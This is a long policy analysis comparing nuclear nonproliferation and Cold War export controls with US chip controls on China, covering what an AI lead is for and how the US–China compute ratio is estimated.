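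There is little evidence that export controls alone ever stopped a determined government, but there is more evidence that they slowed some down. Van der Meer considers them quite effective in slowing the spread of the necessary knowledge and materials, though he acknowledges that the effects of nonproliferation policy are hard to separate from those of economic and technical barriers. Hymans reports in *Botching the Bomb* (2012) that all seven countries that launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that launched one later, only three had succeeded by 2012, and they took about 17 years.

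The slowdown fits the timing of export controls, which began in the 1970s, but Hymans blames bad management. Most of the later projects belonged to authoritarian rulers who interfered with their scientists and drove out professional standards. Both explanations could be true, because a missing part probably delays a badly run project more than a well-run one that can design a substitute.

R. Scott Kemp makes a stronger case against supply controls in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He studied centrifuge development in 20 countries and concluded that nearly any state could now build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or controlled materials. If so, the controls mainly catch governments that try to save time by buying advanced equipment abroad. Kemp therefore wants policy to focus on why states want the bomb.

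Even so, a delay can reduce the number of states that get the bomb if something else ends a program in the meantime. Neither Argentina nor Brazil had built a weapon when civilian governments replaced their military rulers in the 1980s, and by 1991 the two countries had opened their nuclear sites to each other's inspectors. Iraq may have been less than a year from its first test when it lost the 1991 war. Pakistan also faced export restrictions, which may have delayed its program, but no change of government or policy ended it, and Pakistan got the bomb.

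### Latency and breakout time

A state has nuclear latency when it could build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly but hasn't. Between 1939 and 2012, 31 countries had that ability at some point, and ten of them built weapons. Bleek's count is also 31, but by coincidence, because he counts states that were interested in the bomb. Mattiacci and Jones found that latency makes a state more likely to pursue and acquire weapons, but also more likely to give up a program.

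Breakout time is narrower. It is the time a state would need to produce enough fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium, for one weapon. For uranium the basic calculation is

T = W / R,

where W is the enrichment work still to be done and R is the work that the available centrifuges can do in a year.

Before the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, American officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. They wanted at least a year, so that other governments would have time to notice and respond. Making one weapon's worth of uranium from natural ore takes roughly 5,000 units of enrichment work. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 old-model centrifuges, each of which does a little under one unit a year, so breakout from natural ore would take slightly more than a year. Iran could also keep 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, which would have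 shortened the time to about 12 months.

The starting material matters even more than the machines. Natural uranium is 0.7% the isotope that a bomb needs, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90%. Enriching uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the work, and the same 5,060 machines could finish the rest in about five days, not counting the time to rearrange them.

The deal's target was unusually complete as a success criterion. It specified a measure (breakout time), a baseline of two to three months, a sufficient level of one year, and a ten-year period for maintaining that level. After President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, Iran expanded its enrichment, and in 2021 it began producing uranium enriched to 60%. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days. It had fallen by about 97% from the one-year level, while the number of nuclear states had stayed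 at nine.

Breakout time is the nuclear measure most like a technological lead, because it is a duration. Unlike a lead, it has a fixed endpoint, because the material needed for a first bomb doesn't increase when other countries improve their arsenals. It leaves out the time a state with enough uranium would still need to make a working weapon, which could be from several months to more than a year. It also leaves out any machines and material that outsiders don't know about.

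### Nonproliferation in 2026

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. According to *One Year In*, a review of President Trump's nuclear record in the Journal of International Affairs, the attack ended ongoing talks and what remained of the 2015 deal. Shortly before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten weapons after further enrichment. In the months after the strikes, IAEA inspectors could not verify where the material was.

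The strikes probably increased Iran's breakout time, because they wrecked thousands of centrifuges, but they also made that time much harder to calculate. Outsiders can no longer be confident of either W or R, and uranium at 60% needs so little further enrichment that a small hidden plant could finish it.

Some American allies have begun to talk about having their own nuclear weapons. Donald Tusk, Poland's prime minister, told parliament in March 2025 that the country should consider options involving nuclear weapons, and in a survey that year about three quarters of South Koreans supported their country having its own bomb. Whether doubts about American protection lead countries to start nuclear programs is disputed. Solingen found that Japan's interest in the bomb had little connection to how reliable the American guarantee looked, but South Korea's program in the 1970s followed directly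 from an American troop withdrawal.

Other allies want to share existing weapons. Sergejs Potapkins writes for Carnegie Politika that Latvia and Lithuania have been considering whether they could host NATO nuclear weapons in a crisis. Hosting them wouldn't increase the number of nuclear states, since analysts such as van der Meer don't count countries that store American bombs without owning them.

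The existing nuclear states are also giving others less reason to hold back. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Researchers cited by DW found that more warheads are still leaving the world's stockpiles than entering them, but that this will probably reverse in the coming years. Many non-nuclear states regard disarmament as what they are owed for forgoing nuclear weapons, and they press for it at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences, the latest of which was due in spring 2026. The 2015 and 2022 conferences both ended without agreement on a final document, though no state left the treaty as a result.

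Disagreement at a conference is probably less dangerous than one respected treaty member building a bomb. As SWP's *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* explains, non-nuclear states give up nuclear weapons because they expect their peers to do the same. If Poland or South Korea left the treaty, the number of nuclear states would at first rise by one, but their neighbors would have less reason to keep their own promises.

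## How large a technological lead is meant to be, and for what purpose

The Cold War limits on selling advanced technology to the Soviet Union are a closer precedent for today's chip controls than the nuclear treaty is. The United States and its allies began imposing them in 1949, when the Soviet Union already had a huge arms industry and tested its first atomic bomb. They could not keep such a country from having modern weapons, but they could hope to keep it behind, and officials came to measure the gap in years.

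### Lead time in the Cold War

The allies worked through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, an informal body of the United States, most other NATO members and Japan. Its members met in Paris to agree on lists of goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machines. They disbanded it in 1994.

In 1976 a Defense Department task force argued, in what became known as the Bucy report, that the government should worry less about finished products, such as computers or trucks, and more about the know-how to design and manufacture them. According to a paper from the Hoover Institution, the task force wanted to preserve American lead time in important military technologies, but accepted that the Soviet Union might eventually catch up. Lead time here means the number of years by which the Soviet Union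 lagged behind.

How well CoCom did depends on its goal. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of what CoCom implies for controls on China, concludes that CoCom clearly failed if it was meant to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal. Whether it succeeded in keeping the West ahead is less clear. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export-control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Soon afterward, the CIA revealed that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. The economist Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology, said only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint.

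Mountain's estimate is the closest thing to a measure of CoCom's success, but it covers the whole lead, only part of which came from the controls. He was also judging his own program. *Hard Then, Harder Now* treats Soviet industry's difficulty in absorbing foreign technology and spreading it between factories as perhaps the main reason for the gap, so the Soviet Union might have trailed by several years even if the West had sold it everything.

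Critics call CoCom porous because the Soviets got around it through smuggling, espionage and purchases in third countries. In 1987 American analysts found that new propellers had made Soviet submarines much harder to hear. Investigators discovered that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had broken CoCom's rules by selling the Soviets advanced milling machines. An average lead of several years in electronics did little to offset the difficulty of detecting the quieter submarines.

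The controls also expanded, which made them harder to enforce. Civilian and military engineers share much of their know-how, so the Bucy report's approach covered far more of the economy than a list of products would have. The task force even favored controls on ordinary commercial computers, because using them would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. As the lists lengthened, allied governments and companies stood to lose more sales, which gave them more reason to cheat.

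### From relative advantage to the largest possible lead

Before 2022, American officials generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead of China in important technologies, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026). This policy of relative advantage let Chinese companies buy most technology except the newest. When the first Trump administration restricted sales to Chinese chipmakers in 2018, it blocked only sales of the latest manufacturing equipment and sales to a few specific companies.

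Under relative advantage, the best chip a Chinese company may buy improves along with the best chip in existence. If chips double in performance every two years and the rule keeps Chinese buyers one doubling behind, the best American chip is always twice as good as the best one they may buy. If the government instead freezes the limit at today's level, the American chip is four times as good after two years and 16 times as good after six, unless China learns to make chips better than the limit allows.

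In a speech on 16 September 2022, a few weeks before the first big round of chip controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, abandoned the goal of keeping only a relative advantage in technology (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He said the old "sliding scale" policy, which kept the country "only a couple of generations ahead", was no longer enough for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. The new aim was "as large of a lead as possible". He also thought that year's sanctions on Russia had shown that export controls could wear down an adversary as well as deny it technology. Kevin Wolf, an export-control lawyer interviewed in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, called the speech "transformational". The administration went on to set a fixed performance limit for chips and then lowered it. It also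 restricted the machines China would need to make better chips of its own.

A government can pass or fail a test of staying two generations ahead. The new aim of keeping the largest possible lead doesn't define how much is enough, so a government can never show that it has succeeded. It can't clearly fail either, since an official can defend almost any lead as the largest that circumstances allowed. The aim also ignores the downsides of pursuing a larger lead. Officials can nearly always add another restriction, and the aim gives them no reason to stop.

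In *“As Large of a Lead as Possible”?*, Klumpp and Hensing (2024) judge the Biden record by whether the lead grew, which they can check, instead of by the original aim. They think the lead did grow, at extremely high cost. However, any growth at all would pass that test, and they found the evidence too patchy to say whether the larger lead had made the United States safer.

Sullivan (2026) has since written, in *The Tech High Ground*, that Washington needs "a clear definition of success". He adds that a country that pulls ahead on some relative measure has still failed if its people gain neither security nor opportunity. He wants a stronger industrial base, faster military innovation, a world that runs on American digital technology, and a stable enough relationship with China to cooperate where interests overlap. These aims define the purpose of a lead but not how large it needs to be.

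The second Trump administration has moved back toward relative advantage. AI Frontiers cites reports that the administration planned to sell China chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art", and in 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended selling Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. In a clip played on Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stated the broader goal without saying how large the lead should be: "We want to make sure that we keep that lead."

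Officials are measuring the eighteen months from the best American chip, so a chip can be well behind the American frontier and still be better than anything China makes. Nvidia's H200, for example, has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the best Chinese chip, Huawei's 910C. AI Frontiers proposes to match the quality of exported chips to what Chinese chipmakers already sell in quantity, and to limit the number exported so that total American computing power stays at eight or nine times China's. Representative Moolenaar wants a ratio of at least ten, with sales stopping whenever it falls lower.

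A compute ratio does specify how large a lead is enough, but AI Frontiers chose eight or nine mainly because it is slightly below the current ratio, not because of anything the lead is supposed to achieve. It is also unclear how a ratio translates into time. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that ten times the compute is worth about one to two years. In the spring of 2026 the United States had roughly that much more compute, yet its best models were probably only several months ahead.

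### Anthropic's target for 2028

Few documents say how many months of lead the United States needs, but Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) does. It describes two possible futures. In the first, Washington tightens the chip controls, closes off smuggling and access through foreign data centers, and curbs distillation. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and China does not get the abilities that American laboratories release that year until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington leaves the loopholes open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China more than makes up the difference by putting them to use faster in its economy and army.

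This is close to a complete success criterion. The quantity is the lag between Chinese and American models, the baseline is the second scenario, the sufficient level is 12 months and the date is 2028. The level is the weakest part, because Anthropic calls a 12-month lead "enormously advantageous" without showing why it would be enough and six months would not. The baseline has the same weakness as Kennedy's forecast, because the people describing what would happen without a policy were also arguing for that policy.

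Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. It competes with Chinese laboratories, and it is asking the government to limit their access to chips and stop them from copying its models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, adds that many of the people best qualified to criticize the paper now work for Anthropic or hope to. This is a reason to ask how large a lead each intended purpose would require, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

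### Military power and influence over rules

Anthropic expects a government with a better model to be able to use it in the field within weeks. Its best example is its own Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to attack American infrastructure before anyone in the United States had a similar tool for defense. Instead, the developers of Firefox used Mythos to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A lead of a few months could be enough for defense if defenders use the time to fix flaws.

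Other military uses take longer. Ding found that electricity changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications and logistics, and he expects AI to spread slowly too. Slow adoption doesn't by itself cancel a lead, as a little arithmetic shows. If the leader gets a capability L years before its rival, and the two need D₁ and D₂ years to put it to use, the leader has it in the field alone for

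L + D₂ − D₁

years. When both armies need ten years, a one-year lead in the laboratory is still a one-year lead in the field. When the rival needs only eight, it gets there first. Anthropic fears that China would be the quicker adopter. Ding thinks the opposite, noting that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If he is right, the United States can manage with a smaller lead in models than Anthropic wants.

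The length of a lead in months doesn't show whether it is militarily decisive. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that a lead matters when it lets one side do something the other can't detect, counter or recover from, such as disabling the other's weapons through a cyberattack. Drones also need factories, minerals and trained crews, which a better AI model doesn't supply. The Soviet Union trailed in technology from the 1970s on but remained dangerous to NATO.

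A lead is also supposed to give democracies influence over the rules for AI. Anthropic thinks that whoever builds the best systems will shape the norms for using them, and that a large lead would give the United States leverage to get China's cooperation on safety. The lead would have to last until governments had agreed on rules and put them into practice, which could easily take longer than 24 months. Ding objects that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation, especially if future agreements rely on chips' built-in features to verify compliance.

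### Self-improving AI as a finish line

The case for an enormous effort now rests largely on the idea that one side will soon reach a decisive point. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) reconstructs the reasoning behind the controls of 2023 to January 2025. If superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all intellectual work, was only a few years away, delaying China by a few years would let American companies get there first and give the United States a permanent advantage. On this view, it hardly matters how large the lead is or whether the controls eventually stop working. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but he considered this "almost irrelevant" because he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027,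 or by 2030 at the latest.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI in turn, might produce such a point. It would make a lead of the same length matter much more. If capability doubles every year, a laboratory three months ahead has about 1.2 times its rival's capability. If capability doubles every month, it has eight times as much. But the rival still reaches the same level three months later. The lead would become permanent only if the winner used those months to hold the rival back, or if the rival lacked something it needed to keep going. Anthropic thinks China would lack compute, which matters because a laboratory with more of it can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and AI systems doing research would speed up that cycle.

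Even so, Anthropic rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and Sullivan writes that the contest "has no end date". Anthropic's objection is hard to reconcile with its claim that there is a brief window in which to "lock in" a lead. If a lead sustains itself once it is large enough, reaching that size is effectively a finish line, and if it doesn't, the lead can't be locked in. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes the related complaint that the thinking behind the 2022 controls left the advantages of arriving first "unspecified".

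Events in 2026 have made the idea more plausible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Ding observed in May that predictions always seem to put transformative AI two years away, and that Amodei had moved his date from 2026–27 to 2028. But 2028 is within the range Amodei gave ChinaTalk, and the acceleration he described came after Ding wrote.

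AI still can't build its own successors without people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a legal speed limit to stop companies from letting it do so, because he thinks that would be dangerous. A country that plans to stop before that point has no need to reach it first, but it may still need a lead so that it can wait without being overtaken.

### A lead as time to spend on safety

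Amodei gave ChinaTalk an example of this use of a lead. If the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still be 18 months ahead. If the two countries were level, neither could slow down without falling behind. He said no authority stands above the United States and China that could bind them both, as American law can bind all American companies. He favored widening the lead through export controls rather than faster American research, because faster research would use up the time he wanted to gain.

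The example implies that a country can slow down by no more than its lead. According to Bauschard, Amodei's September essay accepts this limit for the democracies. The same essay argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if companies spent it on safety research. A lead of several months is too short to allow that delay, while a lead of 12 to 24 months would be just long enough. This may be the best argument for Anthropic's 2028 target, although the company doesn't derive the number that way.

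Amodei's plan for slowing down, which he calls pacing, relies on more than the lead. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies in democracies to coordinate their speed, and governments to seek agreement with China while keeping the export controls. He also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that the American advantage is large enough for reasonable precautions.

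Others doubt that any realistic lead is long enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, so the United States will probably need a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. He estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. If so, the waiting period would use up most of a lead of several months.

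In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) reaches a more hopeful answer by measuring the lead in compute instead of months. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. This would mean that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. An American laboratory that used only twice its rival's compute for research would then work about 1.4 times as fast, and could make up a six-month delay in around 15 months. On these assumptions, the United States can give up its lead and regain it, as long as the chip controls hold. He adds that a lead is illusory if China can erase it overnight by stealing a model's weights or copying its methods, and he would use some of the time gained to improve security.

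A lead over China would allow American companies to slow down but wouldn't require them to. Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would produce safer AI, and Karpf describes American companies as already racing one another for customers and investors. A two-year lead over China is of little use for safety if each American company is two months ahead of the next and no law slows them all down.

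### The case against a maximal lead

The Brookings article, published in February 2026, argues that strict controls make sense only if superintelligence is near, because otherwise they cut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's biggest chip market and leave it to Chinese competitors. The article reports that Sullivan and a co-author, Tal Feldman, also think the right policy depends on whether AI is accelerating toward superintelligence or about to level off. If it is accelerating, they would tighten controls as far as they can be enforced. The article judged that progress had hit a wall, but this was soon out of date, as Mythos Preview appeared two months later and progress accelerated over the summer.

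The conditional argument holds even though the forecast was wrong, because fast progress doesn't guarantee a decisive point. Suppose the controls cost American companies a fixed amount in lost sales each year. If one side wins for good in three years, the total cost is three times that amount, and almost any total might be worth paying. If the contest never ends, as Sullivan believes, the losses continue indefinitely, while Chinese chipmakers improve and each year of controls gains less. People who think the contest has no end therefore need another reason to want the largest lead possible, and they need to say at what cost they would accept a smaller one.

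Ding warns that the controls may also speed up China's development of advanced chips and push suppliers to arrange their business so that future controls can't reach them. Sullivan and Anthropic both reply that Beijing had made chips a national priority long before the controls. But the controls may still have accelerated that effort by giving Chinese chipmakers customers who could no longer buy American chips. The first Trump administration tried to cut Huawei off from American technology, but the company recovered and developed its own operating system. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes Huawei as arguably stronger than before.

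China might react more dangerously if the lead gets close to what its supporters want. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development if they thought American companies were about to gain a lasting advantage. The risk would be greatest just before the lead became decisive, when China could still prevent it. A moderate lead that China expects to narrow someday might be safer than a larger one it expects to be permanent.

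Klumpp and Hensing think it reasonable for the United States to contain China's military capabilities, but they want Washington to stay open to easing some restrictions if Beijing's policies change in a credible and lasting way. The nonproliferation treaty makes a conditional offer of this kind, promising civilian nuclear technology to states that give up the bomb. But a government that wants the largest possible lead has no reason to relax its controls, whatever China does, so the United States would need a goal that China's behavior could affect.

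## The compute gap

Proposals to keep American computing power at eight, nine or ten times China's depend on being able to measure the ratio. Estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from about three to 31. They differ mostly because analysts count different things, and only a little because the evidence conflicts.

The calculation has four steps. An analyst counts each country's AI chips, converts them to a common unit, decides which chips belong to which country, and divides the American total by the Chinese one:

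G = (sum of n × w for US chips) / (sum of n × w for Chinese chips),

where n is the number of chips of each type and w is that type's performance relative to a standard chip. The usual standard is the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, so analysts give totals in H100-equivalents.

### Counting and converting chips

In the CSIS paper where he criticized national totals, Barath Harithas also used data from the research firm SemiAnalysis to project that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of 3.1 to 1. China's total consisted of about 2.7 million chips that American companies had modified for the Chinese market and 1.9 million from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

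The Huawei part was probably too high. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and data centers, estimates that Huawei had sold about 1.5 million chips of these two types by the end of March 2026 (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*).

A simple count also treats weak and strong chips as equal. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports an October 2026 estimate by Epoch AI that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% by computing power. The United States had acquired 72% of the computing power added since 2022, and 78% of that added in the first half of 2026. These shares imply a US-to-China ratio of between 7 and 8, more than twice the CSIS figure. Epoch AI relied mainly on customs records, which are useful because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging.

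Customs records don't show where chips end up inside China, so Cottier and Bye used satellite images to study one of the country's largest AI data centers, which Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they estimated how much heat the equipment could remove, and therefore how much power the servers could use. Four buildings had room for 286 megawatts. To work out which chips would have filled them, Cottier and Bye used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales and allowed four months between sale and use. They estimated that about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones were running by November 2026. Counting a 910C as 0.76 of an H100, they got a total of 81,000 H100-equivalents.

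The largest AI data center in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. The estimate for Horinger could be well off, since its 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000. With that uncertainty alone, the ratio could be anywhere from 8 to about 31.

The conversion factors are uncertain too. Cottier and Bye count Nvidia's recent B300 chip as 2.5 H100s. Seven weeks earlier, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimated that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, had half the performance of an H100 and a seventh that of a B300, which makes a B300 equal to 3.5 H100s. The estimates probably differ because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, and some chips gain more from this than others. Counting each B300 as 3.5 H100s instead of 2.5 adds 40% to its measured compute, and most B300 owners are American.

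These factors also describe a chip's maximum speed, which chips don't reach in practice. A large training run divides its work among tens of thousands of chips, so its speed depends heavily on how fast they can communicate. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim considers Nvidia's software and networking better than any Chinese alternative. If he is right, the same number of H100-equivalents does less work when the chips come from Huawei than when they come from Nvidia.

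### Yearly output and installed stock

The gap looks much wider when comparing the output of the two countries' chipmakers. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Since each Huawei chip has about a seventh of the performance, Huawei's output would have roughly 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar result on assumptions that favor Huawei. Even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, its output would have 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

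Huawei's main problem is manufacturing. Its Chinese partner, SMIC, can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC does for Nvidia, because US export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. Somala and Bye doubt that China will have its own versions of these machines before 2030. Huawei plans to make its chips larger, adapt them to less precise numbers and wire 8,192 of them into one system, where Nvidia links 72. It also plans to stack layers of circuits, but not in its AI chips until 2030, about two years after Nvidia is due to do so. Somala and Bye conclude that Huawei will stay around four years behind through 2030. Feith was more pessimistic about Huawei's chips in June 2026 testimony, saying that Nvidia's performance lead, then five to eight times, could reach 17 times by 2027.

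Huawei's past output also overstates what China can make alone. According to RAND, Huawei breached the controls by using a proxy company to get about three million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from TSMC. The dies gave China computing power equal to about a million H100s.

The output ratio can be 25 while the installed ratio is seven or eight because China has never relied on Huawei alone. It bought modified American chips while that was legal, and it has smuggled others. Nvidia's output also differs from the American total, because Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips too and Nvidia sells many of its own to other countries.

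Policy affects how much AI computing power a country acquires each year even more than it affects how much the country produces. In October 2025 the think tank IFP estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if Washington banned all AI chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. If Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a chip Nvidia had proposed for China, the United States would obtain less than four times as much.

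Such changes quickly affect the installed total because most of the world's AI computing power is very new. The total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Suppose the United States starts a year with seven units and China with one. If the American stock grows at the world's rate, the United States adds about 16 units. If that is 31 times what China acquires, China adds half a unit and the installed ratio rises to 15. If it is only four times as much, China adds four units and the ratio falls to 4.6. An estimate of the installed gap can therefore be badly out of date within a year.

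| What the estimate compares | US-to-China ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, projected for the end of 2025 | 3.1 | CSIS |
| Total computing power, 2025 | 6.4 or about 10 | RAND |
| Computing power acquired since 2022 | 7–8 | Epoch AI, in 何 |
| Total computing power, October 2026 | 9 | Parrack |
| Colossus 2 and Huawei's Horinger data center, November 2026 | About 14 | Cottier and Bye |
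| Nvidia's and Huawei's output, 2026 | About 25 | Somala and Bye |
| New computing power in 2026 with no exports to China or smuggling | 31 | IFP |

RAND appears with two figures because Heim writes that the United States has roughly ten times China's compute, but his chart shows 77% for the United States and 12% for China.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is one reason estimates of China's total compute tend to be too low. Analysts estimate smuggling by comparing the exports one country reports with the imports the other reports. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

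SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found a far larger mismatch in Taiwan's trade with China, which reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Much of this gap has an innocent explanation. Taiwan records where it ships a server, whereas China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia appears as trade from Taiwan only in China's statistics. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, which companies may freely sell to China. But the Malaysian and Indonesian shipments averaged $350,000–450,000 per unit, a price that Nanos and colleagues associate with AI servers. They estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

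They also say their data show over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. This figure is harder to check because SemiAnalysis reserves much of the detail for subscribers. If an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly a million of them.

A million smuggled H100s would noticeably change the ratio of US to Chinese computing power. According to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), Epoch AI's July 2026 list of more than 60 very large data centers, finished or under construction, represented about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's AI computing power. That implies a world total of about 44 million. If the United States has 75% of that and China has 10%, they have about 33 million and 4.4 million, a ratio of 7.5. If China's share left out a million smuggled H100-equivalents,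 the true ratio would be about six.

Estimates of chip smuggling have risen steeply. In the spring of 2025, Heim wrote that even the highest estimates were typically in the tens of thousands of chips, and he thought the TSMC affair mattered far more. Part of the increase may reflect better detection, but Nanos and colleagues found that the average price of the suspicious shipments rose sharply only in 2026, which suggests that smuggling itself grew.

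### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

The other large error comes from remote access, because the chips that Chinese companies rent overseas never enter China. Such rentals were mostly legal until November 2026, and US officials had little idea how common they were. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency was still mapping them in August, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice.

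Chinese companies can't rent more chips than cloud providers have available. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves 16 million, and subtracting chips reserved for American frontier laboratories leaves about 9 million. Chinese companies probably rent far fewer than this maximum, since they are only some of the customers.

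The South China Morning Post, as relayed by ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), puts China's remote access lower, at the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Adding a million rented H100s as well as a million smuggled ones to China's total would lower the ratio from 7.5 to about five.

Whether rented chips count toward China's total depends on how an analyst assigns chips to countries. Suppose a Singapore company such as Megaspeed, which US prosecutors are investigating, owns 10,000 Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center, and a Chinese laboratory rents all of them. A count by location assigns the chips to Malaysia, a count by ownership to Singapore, and a count by use to China. If someone then ships the servers to Shanghai, a count by location should also assign the chips to China, but the analyst can make that change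 only after learning of the move.

Official action did not reliably show how many chips Chinese companies were using in this way. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its Entity List, so exporters need a license to supply them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* says reports had emerged that the department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted it, and that the listing had stalled for months.

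The remote-access rule came eight days before the listing. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The bureau said it wanted to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments. The rule also requires licenses for data centers in Malaysia and four other countries. Malaysian data centers had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Parekh (2026) summarized in the newsletter *AI*.

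The rule could greatly reduce the compute that Chinese companies can use, but it would barely change a count of compute by location. According to Nanos and colleagues, within three weeks Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and data center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips. Losing access to those chips wouldn't lower China's total in such a count, because they were never included in it.

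Nanos and colleagues also note that Chinese companies may legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. A count by location wrongly adds the computing power of these data centers to the American total and leaves it out of the Chinese one.

### Rhodium's scenarios for 2027 and 2030

Rhodium Group's analysis, published on 2 December 2026, avoids part of this problem. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, wherever it is. It then projects the ratio under two American policies and two outcomes for Chinese chipmaking.

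In the first scenario, President Trump seeks deals with Beijing, and Chinese firms rent American computing power through the big American cloud companies. In the second, Washington strictly enforces controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. This raises the 2027 ratio from six to 12. Rhodium considers it necessary to close the routes for smuggling and unregulated rental under either policy.

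| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms rent through American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement and no H200 sales | 12 | 17 | 5 |

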